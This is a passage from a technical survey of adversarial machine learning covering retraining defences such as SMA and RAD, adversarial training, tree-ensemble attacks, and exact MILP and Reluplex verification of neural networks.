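Clustering changes the problem before the first round by replacing the messages in each cluster with their mean. The mean of a cluster of zero-one lists usually contains fractions, such as 0.4 of the word "money", so the representative adversary's ideal is a message that nobody could send. Averaging can also hide losses. Suppose two spam messages in a cluster score 3 and −1, and the spammers send both unchanged. Their hinge losses are 0 and 2, which average 1. The mean message scores 1 and has a loss of 0, so the cluster adds no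 loss to the program's objective even though one of its two messages gets through.

The approximate oracle is easier to defend in the 2014 model, where the attackers themselves use Lowd and Meek's algorithm. In the 2018 model, CMBC attackers know the weights and find the minimum-cost disguise, so an oracle that misses it is wrong. A better oracle was feasible. If all changes cost the same, the attacker can find the minimum-cost disguise by making the changes that lower the score most, in order, until the message gets through. If costs differ from word to word, the attacker faces the knapsack problem that Dalvi and colleagues solved in milliseconds. Cross-substitution complicates the search because the cost of one change then depends on the others.

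A perfect oracle and no clustering would still not make the loop exact. Because SMA's attackers are not zero-sum, its master problem need not give a lower bound on the best achievable loss. (In the two-word example, where the learner maximised, the corresponding bound was an upper one.)

The attacks in the table show this. Suppose w is fixed and T contains only A, with a cost of 2 and a score of −3. The CMBC attacker sends A, and the hinge loss is 4. If B is added, with a cost of 1 and a score of −0.5, the attacker switches to B because its cost is lower, and the loss falls to 1.5. The master problem therefore overestimated this filter's loss while B was missing.

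Such an overestimate can end the search at the wrong filter. Suppose the learner can also choose a second filter, whose loss is 2 whether or not T contains B. With only A in T, the first filter's estimated loss is 4, so the master problem selects the second. If the oracle finds no new attack on the second filter, the loop stops and B never enters T. The first filter would have been better, because its true loss is 1.5.

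With an exact oracle and the corrected constraints, stopping proves that the program has calculated the final filter's loss correctly for the adversaries it includes. It proves nothing about filters that the master problem rejected using an incomplete T, so the 2014 description is more accurate.

The hinge loss causes this failure because it penalizes the learner more for a spam message that gets through with a score of −3 than for one with a score of −0.5. If the learner instead minimized the number of spam messages that get through, giving a CMBC attacker more options could only raise that number, and the lower bound would hold again. That objective would need even more binary variables.

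### Comparisons with other filters

Li and Vorobeychik tested SMA on the Enron, Ling-Spam and internet advertisement data. They compared it with an SVM and with the linear-loss and logistic-loss versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction game. After training, they replaced every malicious test message with the simulated attacker's best disguised version of it and measured the error. They ran one set of tests with a cost limit of 5 and a query limit of 5 for attackers, and another with limits of 20 and 10.

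SMA had a much lower error than the alternatives in every case tested. The simpler method of merging substitutes into one feature often beat both versions of the prediction game on Enron, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam, where even the SVM had a fairly low error.

These errors come from attacks on the finished filters, so they do not depend on whether the master problem measured the loss correctly. The comparison still favours SMA, because the simulated attackers in the test used the same algorithm as the oracle in training. The prediction game prepares for a single opponent with real-valued features, and the tests included no such opponent. Some of SMA's advantage probably comes from having the right model of the attacker, and a different method with the same model might have gained that part too.

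The query limits were also far below the many thousands of queries that Lowd and Meek's attack typically needed. Li and Vorobeychik suggest that one query could represent a batch of emails, but an attacker with five or ten attempts can explore few disguises. In the 2018 comparison, they gave the attackers only a cost limit, and SMA again did significantly better than the baselines.

That comparison included a stronger baseline, an SVM with an l∞ penalty. This penalty depends only on the largest weight, so it encourages a filter to spread its weights evenly. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) uses results from robust optimisation to study which penalties protect against which types of attack. When the attacker's cost function is l1 distance, as in most of the SMA work, Li and Vorobeychik identify l∞ as the relevant penalty.

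SMA uses an l1 penalty instead, which is the same for the fragile weights (1, 0) and the robust weights (1/2, 1/2) in the two-word example. Only the attack constraints can therefore push SMA to spread its weights. SMA outperforms the l∞ SVM, which suggests that modelling the attacks directly helps more than choosing the right penalty, at least when the model of the attacker is correct.

### How many words the filter uses

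The l1 penalty reduces the number of nonzero weights, while the attack constraints tend to increase it. Li and Vorobeychik found that this number rose on Ling-Spam and the other two data sets as they allowed the attacker more queries. SMA relied on few words when the attacker was weak, and on more when the attacker could search longer for words that the filter ignored.

The result supports their argument that a filter under attack should keep more features. It also avoids the earlier problem of flat error curves, because here the program selects the features itself. However, the result covers only simulated attackers and small vocabularies.

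Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) approach the same conflict through feature selection in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*. They observe that most earlier research had focused on new classification algorithms, and that few researchers had examined how reducing the feature set affects security. Their method selects features for both accuracy and resistance to evasion, and it also works with nonlinear classifiers.

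### Clusters, running time and the limit on features

Li and Vorobeychik varied the number of clusters to see how much accuracy they were giving up. With 80 to 100 clusters, SMA's error was close to the best they observed, and SMA ran much faster than it did with more clusters.

When a reviewer asked whether the clustering used the attackers' own cost function, Li and Vorobeychik replied that it used ordinary l2 distance. That distance separates two messages that differ only in using "money" or "cash", even if the spammer loses nothing by swapping the words. The reviewer thought that success with l2 clustering probably meant the data contained few distinct adversaries, and Li and Vorobeychik agreed. A hundred clusters might therefore be too few for a more varied collection of spam.

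The same reviewer wondered whether feature substitution was specific to text. Li and Vorobeychik gave Unix commands as another example, since an intruder can copy a file with either "cp" or "cat", but they did not test SMA on such data.

The number of features was a harder limit than the number of adversaries. In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik wrote that clustering and constraint generation let them scale the method to "realistic problem instances". But when reviewers asked why error did not fall with more features in some of the SMA comparisons, as it had in the feature-reduction experiments, Li and Vorobeychik explained that the SMA plots covered a much narrower range of features.

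In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) put SMA's limit at 10 to 30 features. The 2018 version gives the limit as "dozens". On Enron data with 30 binary features, Li and colleagues found that SMA was only slightly more accurate under attack than RAD, a much faster method that retrains on generated attacks.

A vocabulary of 30 words is tiny for a spam filter. Teo and colleagues had handled more than 200,000 features, but their zero-sum attackers required no binary variables. SMA's attackers have their own goals, and the program needs a binary variable for every pair of attacker and attack to represent their choices.

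## Retraining on generated attacks, 2016 to 2018

SMA's MILP could not handle more than about 30 words, but the loop around it had no such limit. An attack oracle can look for evasions of any classifier, and any learning algorithm can train on the evasions the oracle finds. Li and colleagues kept the loop and replaced the MILP with ordinary training. Their method, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), works with neural networks, unlike SMA.

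### The algorithm

RAD needs labelled data, a training algorithm and an attack oracle. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious training example, ask the oracle for the attacker's best response to this classifier.
3. Add every response that is new for that example to the training data, with the label "malicious".
4. Retrain on the larger data set. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the oracle returns nothing new.

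Each new attack adds thousands of variables to SMA but only one training example to RAD. If there are finitely many possible inputs, the loop must end, because the collection of attacks only grows. With real-valued features, the oracle could keep returning slightly different responses forever. The user can then limit the number of rounds or stop once the parameters barely change, but the guarantee below no longer applies. In the experiments, the runs that met the original stopping condition took between 5 and 20 rounds.

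### What the final training loss guarantees

Suppose the loop has stopped at a classifier with parameters w. Its training loss combines the loss on legitimate messages, the loss on malicious messages, and a penalty on large weights. The loss on malicious messages is summed over each original message and every attack collected for it.

Because the loop has stopped, the attacker's best response to w is already among those versions. Now remove all the other versions of each malicious message from the sum. If losses are never negative, removing terms cannot raise the total, and what remains is exactly the adversarial risk of w. Therefore

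adversarial risk of w ≤ final training loss of w.

This argument holds even if training worked poorly, but it requires an exact oracle, one that returns the message the attacker will send. If the oracle misses the best response, or the attacker has two equally good responses and sends the other, that message may be missing from the training data, and the training loss then does not bound the damage.

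Li and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that RAD minimises an upper bound on the lowest achievable adversarial risk. This holds only if w is a global minimum of the training loss. Suppose training a network stalls at w with a loss of 10, while other parameters v would have a loss of 2 on the same data. The loss of 10 is still a valid bound on the risk of w, but the loss of 2 is not a valid bound on the risk of v, because v may be vulnerable to attacks that the loop never generated. A global minimum is within reach for a linear SVM or a logistic regression, because training them is a convex problem, but it is not assured for a neural network.

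Even a global minimum can be a bad filter, because RAD adds up the losses from all the collected attacks and the attacker sends only one. The earlier two-word filter, whose weights sum to at most 1, shows how this can go wrong. Let the loss be 1 minus the score. The first two rounds go as they did with constraint generation, and add both one-word messages to the training data. The training loss on the original and the two edited messages is now

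(1 − w1 − w2) + (1 − w2) + (1 − w1) = 3 − 2(w1 + w2).

Any weights that sum to 1 give the minimum training loss of 1, so training may return (1, 0) again. The best attack on that filter is already in the data, so RAD stops, and deleting word 1 still defeats the filter completely. The bound holds, since the training loss and the adversarial risk are both 1, but the weights (1/2, 1/2) would have a risk of only 1/2.

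Constraint generation finds (1/2, 1/2) because it counts only the worst attack on each message. Teo and colleagues' column generation also counts only the worst attack, so Li and colleagues are right to reject the suggestion that it is equivalent to retraining. RAD would also find (1/2, 1/2) if it used a squared loss, which penalises one large error more than two smaller ones.

Adding up the losses also gives malicious mail more influence. After ten rounds, one spam message may count eleven times. Averaging over the versions of each message would correct this, but Li and colleagues warn that reweighting or removing attacks loses the guarantee. In the example, the three losses at (1, 0) average 1/3, well below the true risk of 1.

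### An oracle that sometimes misses

Computing the best response exactly is too slow for most classifiers, so Li and colleagues use coordinate greedy, the one-feature-at-a-time search also used in SMA's second attacker model. The search tries every value of a discrete feature and takes a small step down the gradient for a continuous one. For a linear classifier with real-valued features and a smooth, strictly convex cost, these steps lead to the unique best response, so the bound above applies.

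With a neural network or binary features, the search can still miss the best response after L random restarts. Let p_L be the probability that it does, and let B be the number of malicious training examples. Li and colleagues prove a version of their bound that tolerates these misses. It counts each misclassified message as one unit of risk, and holds with probability at least 1 − p if the training loss is increased by

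δ = B·p_L + ½(ℓ + √(ℓ² + 8·B·p_L·ℓ)), where ℓ = ln(1/p).

The first term is the expected number of misses, and the second is a margin for random variation. With 1,586 spam messages, a 1% miss rate and 95% confidence, δ is about 27, of which 16 are expected misses.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it treats the final round as typical. RAD stops when the oracle finds nothing new, so a round when the oracle misses new attacks is more likely to be the last. For a large network, p_L is also hard to measure, because that requires already knowing the best attacks.

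### Spam and handwritten digits

The comparison with SMA used Enron email with 30 binary features. The attackers' cost was exp(λ√(d² + 1)), where d is the straight-line distance between the original and edited messages. With λ = 1, changing one word adds about 1.4 to the cost and changing ten adds about 25. A smaller λ lowers the cost of edits, which makes the attacker more aggressive. The methods were compared by F1 score, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that were spam. RAD's score was close to SMA's, especially when λ was not tiny, and an ordinary SVM did much worse.

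The experiment shows that RAD matches SMA, a good heuristic, on a small problem. This is weaker than Li and colleagues' conclusion that RAD is "nearly indistinguishable from optimal", because SMA clusters the attackers and can stop at the wrong filter, so it is not optimal.

The larger tests used as features either 2,000 word frequencies from Enron or the 784 pixels of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers, each with and without RAD. Accuracy, precision and recall stayed high at almost every λ with RAD, whereas performance without it fell as λ shrank, more steeply on Enron than on MNIST.

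The untreated network was harder to fool than the linear classifiers in these tests, but with binary word features it was the easiest to fool of the four classifiers tried. Results on digit images were also mixed. When the task had two classes, fooling a network took changes that made the digit unrecognisable. In another test, attackers tried to make the digits 1 and 4 pass as 2 or 7, and fooling the network took much less noise than fooling the SVM. The greedy oracle may have missed attacks on the network, which may explain part of this inconsistency.

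On unaltered MNIST images, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was sometimes better. This was probably partly because attacks altered only malicious examples and the classes were easy to separate.

### When the attacker differs from the model

RAD trains against one model of the attacker, and real attackers may behave differently. Li and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch on Enron by training with the exponential cost and then attacking with either a quadratic cost or the cost that makes word substitutions free. The retrained filters still performed well. However, these tests cover only mild errors in the attacker model, because the simulated attacker still minimised score plus cost and only the cost changed.

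Li and colleagues also tested retraining with a model of human behaviour as the oracle instead of the optimising attacker. The model was fitted to data from an earlier experiment by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, in which people edited ten spam and phishing emails to get them past an SVM filter. Li and colleagues then tested the retrained filter on the edits people had submitted. Retraining made the filter significantly more robust, and the human edits were much less effective than the optimised attacks. The evidence is thin because the experiment used only ten emails and its participants were trying to fool the original filter, not the retrained one.

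Malware is a harder test because an edited file still has to run. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2019), Tong, Li and colleagues applied the retraining loop to four detectors of malicious PDF files. Two of them classify a file by its structure (which objects it contains and how they are connected), and the other two by its content and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size.

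The simulated attacker used in training changed feature values directly and was penalized for the distance moved. The test used EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDF files, then runs each result in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that the file is still malicious. Retraining on the simulated attacks adequately protected the content-based detectors but not the structure-based ones.

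Tong and colleagues traced the problem to what they call conserved features, which malware cannot lose without ceasing to work. They identified these features by deleting or replacing objects one at a time and checking in the sandbox whether the malicious behaviour survived. Only eight of the first structural detector's 6,087 features were conserved, and four of those related to JavaScript. When the simulated attacker could no longer change the conserved features, retraining worked for the structural detectors too. Presumably the original attacker had been deleting these features, and retraining on its output taught the detectors not to rely on their best evidence of malware.

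Training on EvadeML made all four detectors robust to EvadeML, but it often failed against other real attacks. Retraining on the simulated attacks, with the conserved features fixed, made the detectors robust to all of them, including one that hid some conserved features by rewriting their names in hexadecimal code. The simulated attacks, though simpler, worked better for training here because they did not fit the detectors to one particular attack program.

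### Exact attacks on decision trees

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) used a MILP to compute attacks, whereas RAD dropped the MILP. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a pixel's value is below 0.3, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines the label.

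The encoding has a binary variable for each test and a variable between 0 and 1 for each leaf. If p1 represents "below 0.3" and p2 "below 0.6" for the same pixel, the inequality p1 ≤ p2 keeps them consistent. The leaf variables of each tree sum to 1, and further inequalities make the chosen leaf agree with the tests that lead to it. Another constraint forces the total to have the wrong sign, and the program minimises the distance from the original input. It needs no big-M constants. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input has a positive total is NP-complete, but the solver solved the problem for ordinary ensembles in acceptable time.

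They compared seven classifiers on telling handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 test images that all seven labelled correctly. The two types of ensemble, boosted trees and random forests, had error rates of 0.25% or less but were the easiest to fool by all four measures of change to an image: the number of pixels changed, the total change, the straight-line distance and the largest change to any pixel. An SVM with an RBF kernel looked the most robust. But the distances for that SVM and for the neural network came from heuristic searches, so smaller changes may also fool them.

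Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees. Boosting builds an ensemble one tree at a time, with each new tree correcting the errors of those before it. Before adding each tree, they attacked all 11,876 training images, then trained the new tree on both the originals and the attacked versions. Solving a MILP for every image would have been too slow, so they used a greedy search that could change up to 28 of the 784 pixels. The 1,000 rounds produced more than 11 million attacks, but each round discarded the previous round's attacks, so no tree trained on more than 24,000 images and RAD's bound does not apply.

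The hardened ensemble had deeper trees than the original and made slightly fewer errors on ordinary images. Fooling it required changing more pixels than for any other model in the comparison. Finding the optimal attack also became much harder. The solver was still searching after a day, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack found within an hour. By the other three measures of distance, the hardened trees were significantly easier to fool than the original ones, because training against large changes to a few pixels had made them more vulnerable to small changes spread over many.

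### Adversarial training inside gradient descent

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each small batch of examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) added an attack to each training step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly changes the batch's inputs in the direction that raises the loss, and projects them back into the perturbation set whenever they leave it. The network then takes one training step on the attacked inputs instead of the originals, and PGD generates new attacks for the next batch.

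RAD trains fully between calls to the oracle and keeps every attack. It can use gradient descent, but it must keep training on the added attacks until the parameters converge. Li and Vorobeychik point out that alternating attacks with single gradient steps loses RAD's guarantee, particularly if the attacked inputs replace the originals. Tong and colleagues consider the two approaches equivalent if gradient descent keeps processing the attacks as they accumulate, a condition that is not met when each batch's attacks are discarded.

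Discarding old attacks also has an advantage. In the two-word example, if gradient training starts at (1, 0), the worst attack deletes word 1, and training gradually shifts weight to word 2 until the weights are nearly equal. They then stay close to (1/2, 1/2), because each step uses only the current worst attack. RAD's sum has the same value for these weights as for (1, 0).

Danskin's theorem provides the mathematical justification for such steps. Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst attack, so the learner can treat that attack as fixed while taking a step. PGD doesn't find the exact worst attack, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. The theorem also covers only attackers who maximise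 the learner's loss. If attackers have other goals, as in SMA, a change in the weights can shift their response in a way that matters to the learner, and this gradient omits that effect. The method may still work in practice. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), cites the RAD experiments as evidence that training on attacks is effective outside zero-sum games.

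Adversarial training is still the leading practical defence. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) reports that it gives the strongest empirical robustness, and that developers use provable defences only selectively because they need more resources. A common benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger networks and more data improve accuracy under attack on this benchmark, but that accuracy has a ceiling near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people.

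Neural networks share the weakness that Kantchelian and colleagues saw in their trees. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark of nine attacks, run at 20 strengths against 16 models, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training against one kind of attack does not carry over to others, and that it scales poorly to larger models. It adds that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference had only hidden the gradients that attacks follow, and adaptive attacks later got past all seven.

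## Exact verification of trained networks, 2016 to 2019

Failed attacks cannot prove that a network is robust, so between 2016 and 2019 several research groups built complete verifiers. Given a trained network, an input and enough time, a complete verifier either returns an adversarial example or proves that the perturbation set contains none. The early ones handled networks with a few dozen to a few hundred ReLUs, and by the end of the period one had handled a network with more than 100,000.

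### A linear program around a single input

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, wanted to measure the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example, where distance is the largest change to any pixel. They first wrote this as an exact optimisation problem with an either-or condition for every ReLU, but considered it intractable, so they fixed each ReLU in the state, active or inactive, that it has at the original input. The network is linear on the region of inputs that produce those states, so finding the nearest input in that region with a particular wrong label is a linear program.

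Every ReLU adds an inequality that keeps the input inside the linear region, but many of these inequalities don't affect the answer. Bastani and colleagues therefore used constraint generation. They started with only the program's equations, such as those linking one layer to the next, and added inequalities when solutions violated them. The generated constraints are borders of the linear region, not attacks or cuts. Bastani and colleagues report a speed-up of an order of magnitude. On LeNet, a small network that classifies MNIST digits, the speed-up was larger, cutting the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

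The method worked well as an attack. When pixels could change by up to 20 on a scale of 255, it found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the MNIST test images, compared with 1.32% for an earlier gradient-based search. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, it found them for 61.5% of images.

The method cannot certify robustness, however, because it searches only part of the perturbation set. Suppose a network has one input x and one ReLU, which outputs max{0, x − 1}, and mislabels the input whenever this output exceeds 1. At the original input, x = 0, the ReLU is inactive, and it stays inactive up to x = 1. The linear program searches only this region and finds no adversarial example, although every x above 2 is one. To save time, Bastani and colleagues also tried only one wrong label, the one with the second-highest score. Their estimate is therefore an upper bound on the distance to the nearest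 adversarial example, while a certificate requires a lower bound.

### The full program for a ReLU network

Binary variables let a single program cover all the linear regions. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give the encoding in its standard form. Let s be the sum that enters a ReLU and y its output, and suppose s is certain to lie between l and u for every input in the perturbation set. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and y = s. Such units are stable and need no binary variable. A unit with l < 0 < u is unstable, and the program describes it with a binary variable z and four inequalities:

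y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ uz and y ≤ s − l(1 − z).

Setting z = 0 turns y ≤ uz into y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 makes the output 0. The inequality y ≥ s then requires s ≤ 0, so the solver can set z = 0 only if the unit is inactive. The remaining inequality, y ≤ s − l, holds because y = 0 and s is at least l.

Setting z = 1 turns y ≤ s − l(1 − z) into y ≤ s. Together with y ≥ s, this makes the output equal to s. The constraint y ≥ 0 then requires s ≥ 0, and y ≤ u always holds. For Kronqvist's unit, which computes 5a − 4b + 3, the constants are u = 73 and l = −67.

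The LP relaxation allows y to be as high as u(s − l)/(u − l), the height of the straight line from an output of 0 at s = l to an output of u at s = u. No linear upper bound on y that uses only the range of s can be tighter. The cuts of Anderson and colleagues improve on it by using the ranges of the unit's individual inputs.

Some networks also contain units that output the largest of several values s₁, …, sₘ. Each value sᵢ, with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, gets a binary variable zᵢ. These variables sum to 1, and for every i the program requires

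y ≥ sᵢ and y ≤ sᵢ + (Uᵢ − lᵢ)(1 − zᵢ),

where Uᵢ is the highest upper bound among the other values. The value with zᵢ = 1 must equal y, and for the rest the upper limit is too loose to matter. If one value's upper bound is below another's lower bound, it can never be the largest, so the program can leave it out.

The rest of the program describes the attack. Pixel j has value x̄ⱼ in the original image and xⱼ after the attack. If each pixel can change by at most ε, the constraints are x̄ⱼ − ε ≤ xⱼ ≤ x̄ⱼ + ε and, for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, 0 ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1. The last constraint uses the encoding of the maximum to require that the largest score among the wrong classes exceed the correct class's score. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the image has a certificate.

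A variant of the program finds the nearest adversarial example by keeping the misclassification condition and minimising the distance from the original instead of fixing ε. To minimise the total change, the program gives each pixel a variable dⱼ that is at least xⱼ − x̄ⱼ and at least x̄ⱼ − xⱼ, and minimises the sum of these variables. To minimise the largest change, it uses one such variable for all pixels. Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver. None of these distances requires additional binary variables.

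### A two-input network by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs, which output y1 = max{0, x1 + x2} and y2 = max{0, x1 − x2}. The correct label always scores 2.5, and the wrong label scores y1 + y2. The original input is (0, 0), and each coordinate can change by up to 1. Both incoming sums then range from −2 to 2, so both units are unstable. The program maximises y1 + y2 − 2.5 subject to

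- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- y1 ≥ 0, y1 ≥ x1 + x2, y1 ≤ 2z1 and y1 ≤ x1 + x2 + 2(1 − z1)
- y2 ≥ 0, y2 ≥ x1 − x2, y2 ≤ 2z2 and y2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 2(1 − z2)

with z1 and z2 equal to 0 or 1.

The relaxation has a maximum of 0.5, which is too high for a certificate. It reaches this value, for instance, at the input (1, 0) with both binary variables set to 3/4. Each ReLU can then output 1.5, although its true output at that input is 1.

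Branch and bound splits on z1. With z1 = 0, the output y1 is 0 and y2 is at most 2, so the objective is at most −0.5. With z1 = 1, the relaxation still reaches 0.5, at (1, 1), so the solver also splits on z2. If z2 = 0, y2 is 0 and y1 is at most 2. If z2 = 1, the two outputs add up to 2x1, which is also at most 2. The maximum is therefore −0.5, and the original input is certified. The nearest point where the wrong label ties with the correct one is at a distance of 1.25, for example at (1.25, 0).

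The same network is much easier to verify around (3, 0). Both sums then range from 1 to 5, so both units are stable and the proof requires no binary variables. The label cannot change because y1 + y2 equals 2x1, which is at least 4 throughout the perturbation set.

### The first MILP verifiers

Several groups developed this approach in 2017. Their encodings were similar, and the main difference was how they obtained the bounds on each unit.

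Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used one large constant M for every unit. They checked whether any input in a given set can produce an output in another given set, and tested this on a small network that balances a pole on a moving cart. For a range of states in which the pole leans 4 to 5 degrees one way, they proved that the network always strongly favours pushing the cart that way. To keep rounding errors from making a reachable output look unreachable, their program allows tiny mismatches between layers and minimises the total, which they capped at 0.000001 in most of their tests.

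Smaller big-M constants give a tighter relaxation. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, obtained them by interval arithmetic, which passes the range of each input through the network one layer at a time. For harder cases, they computed a unit's range with a small MILP covering the few layers before it. In one test, they checked whether a network with four hidden layers of 50 units was robust at a particular digit. The solver ran out of time after an hour both with M = 10,000 and with constants from interval arithmetic. With the small MILPs and a rule to branch on early layers first, it finished in 66 seconds. On an easy case, the same steps raised the time from 0.3 to 19 seconds.

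Cheng and colleagues also tried to compute a single bound on the perturbations that a network tolerates at every possible input. Inputs near the border between two labels would make this bound close to zero, so they considered only inputs that the network labels with a chosen level of confidence. Computing the bound for one network with just 70 hidden units took 37 minutes, even with heavy parallelization.

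Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the smallest total change to an image of a digit d that makes a network classify it as d + 5 (or d − 5), with a score at least 20% above every other label's. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. They computed upper and lower bounds for each unit by solving two MILPs per unit, layer by layer from the first. For a network with 70 hidden units, this raised the share of problems solved within five minutes from 7% to 67%. For networks with nearly 200 hidden units, solving the problem for one image could still take an hour or more.

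Dutta and colleagues published another verifier in 2018. According to Tjeng and colleagues, it used interval arithmetic and, like the verifiers of Cheng and Lomuscio, the same constant M on both sides of zero.

### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoided binary variables by modifying the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex can start from values that violate some constraints and repair the violations one at a time. Reluplex gives each ReLU separate variables for its incoming sum and its output, and treats an output that doesn't equal the ReLU of the sum as another violation to repair. The algorithm splits the problem into an active and an inactive case for a ReLU only if that ReLU needs repairing five times.

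One example in the Reluplex paper is a network that computes max{0, x} + max{0, −x}, and the question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output of at least 0.5. Starting with every variable at zero, Reluplex raises the network's output to 0.5, then the first ReLU's output, then that unit's incoming sum, and then x itself. Finally, it lowers the second unit's incoming sum to −0.5. All the conditions now hold, so Reluplex has found a solution without any case splits.

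The main test of Reluplex was on a prototype system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system consisted of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, meant to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that one of the networks advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof took more than five hours. For another property, Reluplex found an input where a network's advice differed from the table's.

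They also compared Reluplex with Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, on eight simple queries. Gurobi answered three of them in about a second each, but ran out of time after four hours on each of the other five, which required case splits. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested how quickly the programs find a solution, not how quickly they prove that none exists.

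Tjeng and colleagues soon outperformed Reluplex by using Gurobi with a better encoding. Their method found nearest adversarial examples for small MNIST networks 100 to 1,000 times faster, although they took Reluplex's times from another group's paper. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues do not rule out false proofs caused by rounding. Researchers are still building on Reluplex, most recently in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

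### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. The network has an input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable and computes

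Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max{0, 1 − t},

where the second sum runs over the clauses and t adds up a clause's three entries, counting xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. ReLUs can compute the absolute values, because |v| = max{0, v} + max{0, −v}.

The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every xᵢ is 0 or 1. The second sum is then zero only if every clause contains at least one true entry. The network can therefore output n/2 if and only if the puzzle has a solution. This is also a certification problem, since the permitted inputs form a ball of radius ½ around the point where every xᵢ is ½. The original proof failed at the step meant to force each input close to 0 or 1, because its test accepted every value in between.

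Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is in NP by using a list of which ReLUs are active as a short certificate. It can be checked quickly because only a linear program remains once those states are known. The problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. The states of stable units are already known, so with k unstable units a verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs, however large the network is.

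### Tighter bounds and exact error rates

Tjeng and colleagues got most of their speed from how they computed bounds. Interval arithmetic is fast but treats the inputs to a unit as unrelated. If the two-input network had another unit that received y1 + y2, interval arithmetic would give it an upper bound of 4. Maximising y1 + y2 over the LP relaxation gives 3, and the true maximum is 2. Because linear programs take longer, Tjeng and colleagues started with interval arithmetic and solved linear programs only for units whose sign was still uncertain. A tighter range would not improve the encoding of a unit already known to be stable.

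An ablation study measured the effect of each technique by removing it from the verifier. The test network had 4,804 ReLUs and classified MNIST digits, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1.

| Version of the verifier | Computing bounds (s) | Solving the MILP (s) | Total per image (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every unit | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
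| Bounds valid for all images, not just the perturbation set | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| Same constant M on both sides of zero | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 3% |

(The third version also needed about an hour once, to compute bounds that it could reuse for every image.)

Using separate constants for the two sides made by far the biggest difference. If a unit's incoming sum lies between −3 and 1 and the program uses M = 3 for both sides, the relaxation allows an output of 2 when the sum is 1, twice the true value. Such errors loosen the bounds in the following layers, which presumably leaves many more units of uncertain sign and therefore many more linear programs to solve. The earlier MILP verifiers, apart from Fischetti and Jo's, probably had this problem, but Tjeng and colleagues could not run the earlier verifiers directly because their code was not public.

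For this network, the verifier took about ten hours on eight processors to determine whether each of the 10,000 test images had a misclassified version in the perturbation set. The exact adversarial error, the share of images that did, was 4.38%. Known attacks and proofs had previously placed it between 4.11% and 5.82%. The 4.38% figure was the first exact adversarial error for an MNIST classifier.

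Exact results also show how much gradient attacks miss. On a network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, PGD gave an adversarial error of 39.22%, but the true figure was 48.98%. The network misclassified 26.13% of the images even without an attack, so PGD missed more than two fifths of the correctly classified images that had adversarial examples. More random starting points would presumably have found some of them. PGD failed most often when the nearest adversarial example was only just within the limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network trained to have its adversarial examples at that distance could look robust to PGD without being robust.

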